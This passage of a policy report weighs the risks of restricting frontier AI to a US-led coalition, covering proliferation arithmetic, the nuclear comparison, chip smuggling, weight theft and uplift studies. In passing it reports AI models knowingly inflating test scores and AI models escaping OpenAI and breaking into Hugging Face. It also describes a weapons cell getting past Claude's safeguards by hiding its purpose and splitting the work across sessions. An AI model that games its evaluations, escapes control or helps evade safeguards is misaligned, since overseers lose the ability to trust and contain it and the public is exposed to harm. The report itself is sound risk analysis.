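In the worked example, the leader is thirty months ahead in capability but can pause for only six months before the follower catches up. If AI sped up safety research as much as everything else, the leader could do thirty months' worth of it during the pause. But it would be relying on AIs to do the research before it had established that they were safe, and the models in Epoch AI's test knowingly inflated their scores.

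A leader that didn't pause would have to turn its lead into an advantage that would outlast a slowdown in AI progress. Within six months it could find and fix flaws in important software, but it couldn't build a chip factory or a power station unless AI also made construction much faster. The coalition would therefore need to start such construction projects before it automated AI research, and limit its rivals' supply of chips until the projects were finished.

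The leader would also have to divide its chips between research and other uses, because compute that runs safety tests, serves hospitals or strengthens cyber defences is not available for the experiments that keep the laboratory ahead. Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal once the United States is clearly winning would ease this trade-off somewhat, since an agreement could preserve part of the advantage after the race had ended. The deal would have to come while the capability gap was still wide, because China would have less reason to accept American terms once the gap narrowed.

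The leader could instead use its advantage to stop everyone else from catching up, through sabotage or threats. That would be the most effective way to make the lead permanent, but a government able to do this to China could also do it to its own allies.

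## Does danger grow with the number of states and groups that hold the technology?

The case for excluding friendly countries rests on the claim that every additional state or group with the technology adds danger. Whether that is true depends on which danger the coalition wants to prevent.

### Four dangers

The risk of deliberate mass harm depends much more on who holds the technology than on how many do, because hardly any government wants to kill a great many people or wreck the systems they depend on. The number still matters a little, because every holder employs people who might misuse what they have access to. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory had sent them.

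The number of developers matters most for the risk of accidentally losing control of an AI system, because developers with friendly intentions can still make mistakes. That number is larger than the number of countries, since each laboratory can make its own mistakes. Some developers are more careful than others, but membership of the coalition doesn't guarantee care. For example, the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from OpenAI, a US company.

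A war between holders of the technology requires at least two of them, and the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of holders. Three states form three pairs, and thirty states form 435, but most of those pairs have no quarrel that could lead to war. Adding Canada would hardly change the risk, while giving the technology to one of two hostile neighbours might change it a great deal.

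The risk that governments will use AI to repress their own people depends almost entirely on which governments have it. Each additional repressive government raises the risk, whereas another stable democracy adds little. A repressive government can also buy or rent AI instead of developing it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes surveillance systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents among the activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Limiting development to the coalition would not prevent that kind of use.

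### The arithmetic of more holders

Suppose each holder has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The figures below are illustrations, since nobody knows the value of *p*.

| Holders | Yearly risk from each | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | Chance in ten years |
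|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 33% |
| 3 | 2% | 6% | 45% |
| 30 | 2% | 45% | over 99% |
| 3 | 18% | 45% | over 99% |

A group of three would therefore be as dangerous as a group of thirty only if each member were about nine times as dangerous as a typical holder among the thirty. That is a strong argument for a small group. But three holders accumulate the same risk in ten years as thirty do in one, so keeping the group small mostly delays the danger, and the coalition would have to use that time to reduce each member's 2% annual risk.

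Thirty is also a high estimate of how many holders there would be without the restriction, because frontier development is already too expensive for most countries. If the restriction would instead cut the number of holders from six to three, the yearly risk would fall from about 11% to 6%. That reduction is still worthwhile, but much smaller than the table suggests.

Holders also differ in how much risk they run. If 29 careful holders each ran a yearly risk of 0.1% and one reckless holder ran a risk of 20%, the total would be about 22%. Excluding all 29 careful holders would reduce it only to 20%, while stopping the reckless one would reduce it to 3%. A coalition that kept out India and Brazil but could not stop the reckless developer would offend most of the world and lower the risk by only about two percentage points.

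### When one holder's risk depends on the others

The calculation assumes that each holder's risk stays the same whatever the others do. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that racing to be first encourages developers to neglect safety and governments to weaken their rules. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that this is already happening among AI companies. If racing tripled the yearly risk from each of three holders from 2% to 6%, the total would be 17%, about the same as for nine holders who weren't racing.

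A race needs only two close competitors, so removing twenty countries that are far behind would do little to slow the leaders. The United States and China are the two closest competitors, and Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If the restriction led China to start racing, fewer states and groups might hold the technology, but each leader might pose more danger.

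Developers that share safety methods can all fail at once. Suppose that thirty developers rely on the same technique, which has a 2% chance each year of failing for all of them. The chance of any catastrophe in a given year is then 2%, compared with 45% if each developer had an independent 2% risk, but a failure would cause thirty catastrophes. The average is 0.6 catastrophes a year in both cases. It is better for the failures to coincide if a single catastrophe would end civilisation, but better for them to happen separately if people could recover from one catastrophe and not from thirty at once.

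Real developers probably fall somewhere in between. They read many of the same papers, and some train their models on the outputs of other developers' models, so their models are likely to share some flaws. But each developer also makes its own mistakes in security and testing. More holders therefore increase the risk of losing control, but probably by less than the 45% figure implies.

### What a terrorist group would need

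A terrorist group could not train a frontier model. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, reportedly had assets of up to a billion dollars. That would pay for only a small part of the five-gigawatt cluster that Belfield expects a frontier training run to need in 2030. A group with published or stolen weights would need far less, since one or two rented servers can run one copy of a large open-weight model. One copy could be enough to get advice about a weapon, but automating AI research would take many copies and far more chips for experiments.

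A group can also get access to AI by opening an account. Anthropic describes a weapons cell in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of human software engineers while working on a guided rocket and planning a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but it got others through by hiding its purpose and dividing the work among separate sessions. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the cell had simulation tools that worked without Claude.

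Having more developers increases the risk from terrorists mainly by giving them more places to get a model. Terrorists need only one developer to publish a dangerous model, and even twenty developers add little to the risk if they guard their models well.

Few groups have seriously tried to acquire weapons that could kill thousands, and those that tried mostly failed. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and its own laboratories, yet its attacks with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s killed nobody. Its subway attack killed 13 people at the time and injured thousands. In Oregon in 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh made 751 people ill by contaminating restaurant salad bars, but nobody died. Al-Qaeda began work on anthrax in Afghanistan, but the American invasion of 2001 ended it.

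These cases are reassuring if the hard part is obtaining materials and producing a weapon that works outside a laboratory, but much less so if the groups mainly lacked good advice, which AI can supply.

### What AI adds to a biological attack

Researchers use the word "uplift" for the help that AI gives beyond what people could get elsewhere. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines it as the increase in an adversary's capability over what other public tools, such as search engines and open literature, would allow. The paper covers only attacks that could cause at least 100 casualties.

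*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about physical laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the developers' safety filters. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, without instructions, on tasks that modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

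The AI group did get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have hindered the group slightly or helped it a lot, but a tenfold effect is very unlikely for those models.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations to examine a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group were recorded as getting it right, but only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked. The models had often given wrong advice, including several mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Twelve of the 29 people with a workable plan (41%) succeeded at the hands-on stage. Those 29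 may have been more able than the others, so good advice might not have helped everyone as much. But a lack of manual skill was clearly not the only obstacle.

Some biologists doubt that tacit knowledge is much of an obstacle. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, since five people completed the core tasks with only the internet for guidance. But those people had a well-stocked laboratory and no need to hide, and a terrorist group would lack both advantages.

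AI helps far more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks with an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not making full use of the models.

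Results for newer models are mixed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices used either Beam or Kimi K3 to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. It concludes that neither model gave them material uplift, but the trial had few participants and one extreme result, so it cannot rule out a moderate effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites evidence that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. A novice could still fail with accurate guidance, but it removes one of the main reasons novices failed in 2025.

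People who already have laboratories may gain more. Anthropic gives five examples of biological work that could be misused, all involving working scientists and most of them linked to state programmes. It does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. In one case, a platform served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not sell its models, and used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the operator, who regained access within days. Restricting development would not stop such customers unless the coalition also controlled who used its models.

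### What AI adds to a cyberattack

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted simulated attacks, half of them with AI. AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed an entire attack, and almost nobody finished the harder ones. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are now more than a year old.

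Newer models can carry out long attacks without a skilled person. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tests models on two simulated attacks, one of 32 steps on a corporate network and one of 7 steps on an industrial control system. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results overstate what the model could do to a well-protected company.

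According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months three months earlier. AISI found in 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months. Its later tests found a smaller gap, but those tests came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

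Criminals already benefit from AI. Anthropic reports that suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a software provider and extracted data from about 200 of its customers. They also copied login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. None of this involved Anthropic's most capable models. The criminals wanted money, but a group that wanted to cause chaos could use many of the same methods against hospitals or power companies.

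A state would still have an advantage over such a group even if both had the same weights, because it would have more compute. AISI found that models got further through its simulated attacks when they used more compute. Each time compute was multiplied by the same factor, they progressed by a similar amount, and AISI saw no sign of a limit. Controls on chips could therefore reduce the harm a group does with a model it already has.

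### The nuclear comparison

In March 1963, President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six weapons and dismantled them, and three former Soviet republics gave up the warheads left on their territory. American security guarantees and the Non-Proliferation Treaty helped limit the spread, but many countries also decided that a bomb would cost too much and make them less safe.

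Nuclear weapons spread to fewer states than forecasters in the 1960s expected, which is a good reason not to assume that a dangerous technology must spread everywhere. Political scientists still disagree about how much danger the world avoided as a result. Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan set out the two sides in their 1995 book *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*.

Waltz argued that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons might make war less likely. He reasoned that a government won't start a major war if it expects to lose its cities, however badly it wants its neighbour's territory. Even a government that isn't especially wise or humane can see this, and its neighbour needs only a few weapons that would survive a first strike. Waltz therefore thought new nuclear states would probably behave much as the old ones had.

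Sagan replied that military organisations, with their own routines and interests, control the weapons. Their officers may favour attacking a rival before it finishes its first bomb. The organisations may also fail to build forces that can survive an attack, and they have accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US Air Force carried out a scheduled test launch of a long-range missile from a California base where it had put nuclear warheads on other missiles. Every new nuclear state adds another organisation that might do something similar.

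The nuclear record partly supports both views. No two nuclear states have fought a full-scale war. But India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both tested weapons, and exchanged strikes again in 2025. Nine countries over eighty years also provide too little evidence to rule out a small yearly chance of disaster.

Sagan's concern about attacks on unfinished programmes also applies to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. A state that expected its rival to automate AI research next year might similarly consider attacking the rival's data centres. This danger exists even with only two holders, and limiting the technology to one side could make it worse.

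Waltz's argument applies less well to AI. A few surviving warheads can deter a far larger arsenal, but an AI system that is a year out of date might be useless against a better one. The political scientist James Fearon argues in the RAND collection that existing nuclear weapons would still deter war between nuclear states. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear rival would need a huge number of things to go right the first time, with no realistic way to rehearse. The rival could also use decoys or hide small bombs in the attacker's cities. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

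If Fearon is right, a new holder of advanced AI would not greatly change the risk of war between nuclear states. He is more worried about individuals and small groups gaining the means of mass killing. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that leaders who feared an AI-enabled first strike could attack even if no such strike were possible. Rendall and colleagues add that AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each expect to win the same war. Sarah Kreps thinks such uncertainty is the main danger, and that a faster but more open race might be safer. A coalition that hid its progress, as Aschenbrenner recommends, would increase that uncertainty.

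### Where AI differs from the bomb

Somebody who steals model weights can give away any number of copies, so the number of holders could jump from three to thousands overnight. A stolen nuclear weapon is still only one weapon, and a country that wants to build its own usually has to spend years producing the material for it.

AI is also useful to almost everyone, so more countries will want advanced AI than ever wanted nuclear weapons, and they will have better reasons. Most governments could give up nuclear weapons without harming their hospitals or factories, which is partly why Kennedy's forecast proved wrong. The same system that speeds up drug research may also help somebody design a pathogen. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so closely mixed that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economic and military secrets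 to tell them apart.

Nuclear weapons protect against other nuclear weapons only by deterring their use. AI can defend more directly, by finding software flaws before criminals do, and it may speed up vaccine development. More holders could therefore mean more defenders as well as more possible attackers. For most defensive work, a country needs only access to a good model, which the restriction would allow. But a supplier can withdraw that access, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June 2026.

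That dependence is one reason to want more governments to have the technology. A single government with far better AI than everyone else could spy on other countries, disable their computers and dictate terms to them. If several governments had comparable systems, each could defend itself and expose or punish abuses by the others. Countries with nuclear weapons already have some protection against the most extreme demands, so this argument applies most to countries without them, including many close American allies.

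A balance of this kind can restrain governments, which have territory and people to lose. It cannot deter a cult that wants to end the world or stop a careless developer from making a mistake.

Checking one holder's power also doesn't require thirty holders. On the 2% assumption, going from one holder to three raises the yearly risk of catastrophe by about four percentage points and creates two possible checks on the first. Going from three to thirty adds another 39 points, and the later holders probably add much less protection than the first few. But holders can only check one another if they can act independently. If the allies in the coalition relied on American chips and American companies' models, each would still add to the risk of catastrophe but could do little to restrain Washington.

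## Can the spread be held back, and for how long?

Limiting the number of holders reduces the danger only if the coalition can enforce the limit. An outsider that wants AI able to do AI research could train its own on chips it buys, smuggles, rents or makes. It could also steal someone else's system, download one whose developer has published the weights, or train a cheaper imitation. According to Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, anyone automating forbidden AI research would probably need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a sufficiently capable model, so a coalition that reliably withheld either one could stop the work.

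Scher was asking how governments could enforce MIRI's proposed halt, but his reasoning applies equally well to the restriction. For now, an outsider also needs expert researchers. Once AI systems can do most of the research, anyone with the weights can replace the experts with copies of the model, and the supply of chips determines how many copies can work at once.

Chip controls are much better at preventing training than at preventing use. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but that a cluster of only a few chips can then run it. The coalition could therefore stop a small state from building a model and limit how many copies it runs, but could not realistically stop it from running one copy it had downloaded.

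### Buying and smuggling chips

The United States has itself partly opened the most direct route for the spread. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to ship its H200 AI chips to China, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang got entangled in a China chip and spy* (2026). Legal sales narrow the coalition's lead just as smuggling does, but a president can stop approving them.

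Smuggled chips are hard to count. Barnett points out that they may leave no formal records for investigators who follow payments and supply-chain documents. Criminal cases cover only the shipments that prosecutors have found. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in June, Senator Elizabeth Warren listed some of the Justice Department's recent allegations. Prosecutors alleged that smugglers had shipped or tried to ship H100 and H200 chips worth $160 million, and had diverted servers worth $510 million. Some chips allegedly reached China through Malaysia and Thailand. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) also reports smuggling to Russia.

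In March, prosecutors charged the co-founder and a sales manager of an American server manufacturer, and on December 8 they added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, to the case. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao coordinated shipments of Nvidia chips to China and used his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. According to the department, some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. One defendant is awaiting trial and the other two are fugitives, so no court has ruled on these allegations.

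Viviani (2026), in *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case*, reports on alleged smuggling worth $2.5 billion. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so $2.5 billion would have bought at most 80,000. On Barnett's figures, a single developer could train a frontier model with that many chips. But Belfield expects a frontier training run in 2030 to need tens of millions of them. Smuggling on the alleged scale could help a Chinese laboratory keep up now, but it would have to grow more than a hundredfold to do so in 2030.

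The alleged method also shows how inspections can fail. *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the defendants are accused of showing American inspectors replica servers after the real ones had gone to China. An inspector who only counts machines would miss the substitution. Belfield's chip registry would make such substitutions harder, and Barnett recommends chips that must continually prove their location to work. Neither measure would help with chips already delivered without such features.

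The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026) reports that Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued to shareholders that data centres built with smuggled hardware will fail because smugglers cannot get Nvidia's support or repairs. Nvidia had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. A lack of repairs would shorten a cluster's life, but that might not deter a buyer who needed it for only one training run.

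### The Nvidia affair

Megaspeed was also central to the events that led to Huang's resignation on November 12, 2026. In October the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence agencies believed a former Megaspeed executive, who had a close relationship with Huang, was passing information to Beijing. China denied trying to entrap him. Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or its secrets, according to the Associated Press account in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (MPR News, 2026). Huang acknowledged an affair in a letter to employees but did not name the woman. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that he broke the law.

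The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) gives the government's chronology of the investigation. The Commerce Department began its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. In June Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list, and federal agents visited Megaspeed's premises. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

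Megaspeed's assets grew roughly 90-fold in about a year, to almost $3 billion by the end of 2024. Whether or not Megaspeed broke the law, a company can evidently acquire a lot of computing equipment before an inquiry cuts off its supply. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illicit exports to China, and it has since hired an American law firm to inventory its chips.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed. The department issued a new rule on November 16, which *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes as the first policy response to the affair. Stricter rules will help only if the department has enough investigators to enforce them and acts on the warnings it receives.

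### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer that can rent American chips in Southeast Asia, as Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly do, has less need to smuggle them. Renting should be easier to control because the owner keeps the machines, can see how much computing each customer uses, and can cut a customer off. Barnett therefore wants governments to limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to use chips remotely, which would keep the hardware in a few large, easily tracked data centres.

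This works only if the owner knows who the customer really is. A developer could rent through a front company, just as Shao allegedly placed orders through his companies. A frontier training run would still be conspicuous, because few customers want tens of thousands of chips at once. But developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites, and a customer who could do that might split the run among several data centres, placing an order of ordinary size with each.

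Barnett suggests defences such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the heavy traffic that distributed training produces. He concedes that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic. For now, a government that required data centres to identify their customers could probably stop most large rentals, but it would need the cooperation of every country with a significant number of chips.

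### Making chips in China

China would not need smugglers or foreign data centres if it could make enough good chips itself. To do that, it would need advanced lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. Barnett writes that this memory, too, comes from only a handful of suppliers. New ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, but China is well past the beginning. Scher includes its largest chipmaker, SMIC, with TSMC, Intel and Samsung among the few companies that make cutting-edge chips.

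China can also partly make up for worse chips by using more of them. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that a Chinese laboratory would have to spend two to three times as much on chips to match an American cluster, and would need more electricity, which China has. A rich government could easily afford this for one important project. It would struggle to do the same for every laboratory and business that wanted to use AI, especially if China's factories could not make enough chips at any price.

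Restrictions on chipmaking machines will probably last longer than the coalition's other controls. Barnett considers it much easier to track new chip production than to find chips already sold. Smugglers can hide servers among other goods, but a lithography machine is harder to hide because it needs regular maintenance and a very large factory. These restrictions cannot take away the factories China already has, though, so China will have at least the computing power its own chip production provides, however well the coalition polices smuggling.

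### Stealing weights

According to Barnett, the weights of the top open-weight models take up about one terabyte. A thief with a steady connection of 100 megabits per second could copy them in about 22 hours. If a company limited all outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the theft would take about three months, which would give security staff far more time to notice it. But a company cannot easily impose this limit on machines that also serve millions of customers.

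The coalition cannot protect a frontier model by locking away a single copy, because training normally puts many copies on different chips and saves numerous earlier versions. Scher thinks company security is unlikely to withstand attacks by well-resourced states. The coalition should therefore assume that China could steal a model if it tried hard enough. Better security might still keep out criminals and most small states.

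Chip controls limit the damage from such a theft. A state that stole an automated AI researcher but had a tenth of the leader's chips could run roughly a tenth as many copies, and would have far less compute for their experiments. It could still do a lot of research, and would no longer have to develop its own system. The coalition could not undo the theft by forcing the thief to delete the file because, according to Barnett, nobody has found a way to verify that every copy is gone.

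### Publishing weights

Publishing a model's weights makes them available to everyone at once, so nobody needs to steal them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July 2026 estimate by AISI that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. Raschka's more general comparison puts the best Chinese open-weight model about three months behind the best public American one. These estimates measure different things, but both gaps are well under a year.

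They also compare only models that people outside the companies can test. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview to only a few organisations, and a laboratory may use a model for its own research long before releasing it. The American lead in AI research could therefore be longer than the gap between public models suggests. But Chinese companies may also hold back their best models, in which case the lead would be shorter.

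The coalition has some control over its own developers, but American courts might restrict what the US government can do. Vagle (2026) explains in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether the US Constitution protects model weights as speech. In any case, most of the capable open-weight models come from China. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have predicted a Chinese crackdown since early 2025, yet the releases have continued. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.

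Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, thought the release of Kimi K3 had compressed a year's worth of policy arguments into a single news cycle. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reported that by October the United States had not put China's open-weight developers on its trade blacklist over distillation. Blacklisting them might make their next models worse, but it would not affect weights people had already downloaded.

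Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate, because a government can make it harder for an outsider to assemble enough of them to run thousands of copies. It could also forbid cloud companies to host a particular dangerous model, which would inconvenience users without their own hardware but not those who can buy a server.

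One copy of a one-terabyte model would fit in the memory of sixteen H100 chips. MIRI's draft treaty, which is much stricter than any existing law, would not require a cluster of that size to be in a monitored facility. Chip controls can therefore do little to stop a determined group from using a published model to hack or to get advice about weapons.

### Copying a model through its answers

A developer distilling a stronger model gains most from answers that include the intermediate reasoning, because its own model then learns the method as well as the solution. In October 2026, according to Zhou, Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil Claude. It responded by stopping users from changing earlier parts of a conversation, which had helped them extract the reasoning, and by separating its older models more strictly from its newer ones.

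Such measures make distillation slower and more expensive, but any useful answers a company sells can also be used to train another model. A company could stop almost all distillation by keeping its best model for internal use, but it would lose revenue that helps pay for the next one. Limiting the number of questions each customer can ask costs the company less, but a distiller can get around the limits by opening more accounts.

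Distillation is limited because the student model learns only what the teacher's answers contain, and the distiller still needs chips for training and a good model to start from. A laboratory that relied on distillation alone would always be behind the model it was copying. The danger for the coalition is that a capable Chinese laboratory could use distillation to catch up with few chips, leaving more of its scarce supply for original research.

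### Ideas and people

Research methods are even harder to contain, because a useful idea may be short enough to remember. Scher describes an earlier study in which Barnett examined the innovations behind two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that about half had been developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. A cluster of eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

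Many training methods that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and some important improvements become more or less valuable as a training run grows. A laboratory with few chips can therefore generate plenty of ideas but will struggle to discover which of them work at frontier scale. Learning this from a rival's employee would save it a great deal of compute.

A government could keep track of the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to advance frontier AI, but it would have to interfere seriously with their careers and travel. Even perfect secrecy would gain the coalition only limited time, because outsiders could learn from the open-source community, which Scher thinks may be only several months behind the frontier.

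He also estimates, very informally, that criminalising frontier research worldwide would cut the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. The restriction would not have that effect, because China and other excluded states could keep paying their researchers and treating them as national heroes. Many of the 28 enforcement measures that Scher examines, such as resident auditors and data centre inspections, require the host government's consent. The coalition could use them on its own laboratories to prevent leaks, but abroad it would have to rely mainly on intelligence and whistleblowers.

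### Why the barriers decay

Each year developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability. If a system costs *C* to train today and the compute it needs falls by a factor of *r* each year, it will cost *C*/*r*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years, assuming compute is the whole cost and chip prices stay the same. Barnett cites estimates of *r* from 3 to 60. Cunningham and colleagues put *r* at about 2.5 for matching GPT-2. The table applies these rates to a system that costs $1 billion today.

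| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost after one year | Cost after four years | Time until it costs $100 million | Time until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | $400 million | $26 million | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 3-fold | $333 million | $12 million | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 60-fold | $17 million | $77 | 7 months | 20 months |

The highest rate probably cannot last four years, because it would cut the cost of training a frontier-class model to an implausible $77. But after even one year at that rate, many universities could afford to train the system. Falling chip prices would speed up the decline in training costs, while the cost of researchers and data would slow it.

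These figures also apply only if the outsider knows the improved methods. If the coalition's laboratories kept their discoveries secret, the cost would fall more slowly for everyone else, although outsiders would keep making discoveries of their own. That is the best argument for guarding research methods as well as weights.

Automated AI research would speed up the decay. If it doubled the pace of improvement, the compute needed would fall ninefold each year instead of threefold, and the system's cost would reach $1 million in about 3.1 years instead of 6.3. The coalition would benefit first, but every method that leaked would also make the technology cheaper for outsiders.

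Publication can have the same effect immediately. The outsider no longer has to pay $1 billion to train the system and needs only about $500,000 for sixteen chips to run it. If the cost of training fell threefold each year, it would take about seven years to fall that far.

A state with a hundred times as many chips as its rival can use each new method on a larger scale, so it may stay ahead indefinitely. But it cannot stop the rival from eventually matching the abilities it has today. Chip controls could therefore preserve a military advantage over China for much longer than they could keep any particular weapon-making ability away from terrorists.

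### Losses that nobody can reverse

*The Closing Window* considers what could leave governments unable to restrain AI development if they later decided they needed to. Barnett, who works at MIRI, starts from a system of restraint based on the institute's draft treaty. He lists 15 developments that could make such a system much harder or impossible, and judges whether governments could reverse each one.

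He considers five almost impossible to reverse: continued improvements in training efficiency, the discovery of radically cheaper ways to build AI, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of AI systems that can operate and copy themselves without human help. Six more would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places where governments cannot find them. He thinks governments could recover from the remaining four, such as weak enforcement or a refusal to allow inspections.

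Several of these problems make one another worse. A thousand hidden chips may be too few to train a dangerous model this year but enough after a few years of better methods. The risk from chips a government has lost track of therefore grows even if nobody smuggles another one. Barnett warns that nobody knows in advance how many hidden chips would be too many, so he wants governments to act before they have clear evidence of danger.

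His definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any model that could substantially help to develop another. An AI system able to automate AI research would probably qualify. If so, the coalition would itself take one of the irreversible steps by building the AI that the restriction is meant to reserve for it, and it would have to guard the weights for as long as they remained dangerous. Supporters of the restriction can reply that China would soon build such a system anyway, which is a reason to want to be first but does not make the weights easier to guard.

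Barnett's practical advice nevertheless overlaps heavily with theirs. He wants governments to track existing chips, crack down on smuggling and keep chip production in few places. He would allow chipmaking machines to spread only to places likely to accept inspections later, which might exclude an ally that refused inspections and include a non-aligned country that agreed to them. His classifications are judgements rather than measurements, although the main pattern is supported by the fact that governments can usually find a large factory again after losing control of it but cannot collect every copy of a file.

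### How much delay to expect

Under existing controls, the coalition can expect to reach a given ability about three to seven months before China. That range comes from the gaps between public American models and open-weight ones, and the gap in AI research ability could be different. The range also reflects a period of legal chip sales, foreign rentals, alleged smuggling and distillation, so tighter controls might lengthen the lead. Anthropic's forecast of 12 to 24 months is a reasonable upper limit, though the company would benefit from the controls. A successful theft of the system could reduce the lead to almost nothing, but China might still have too few chips to use it as widely as the United States.

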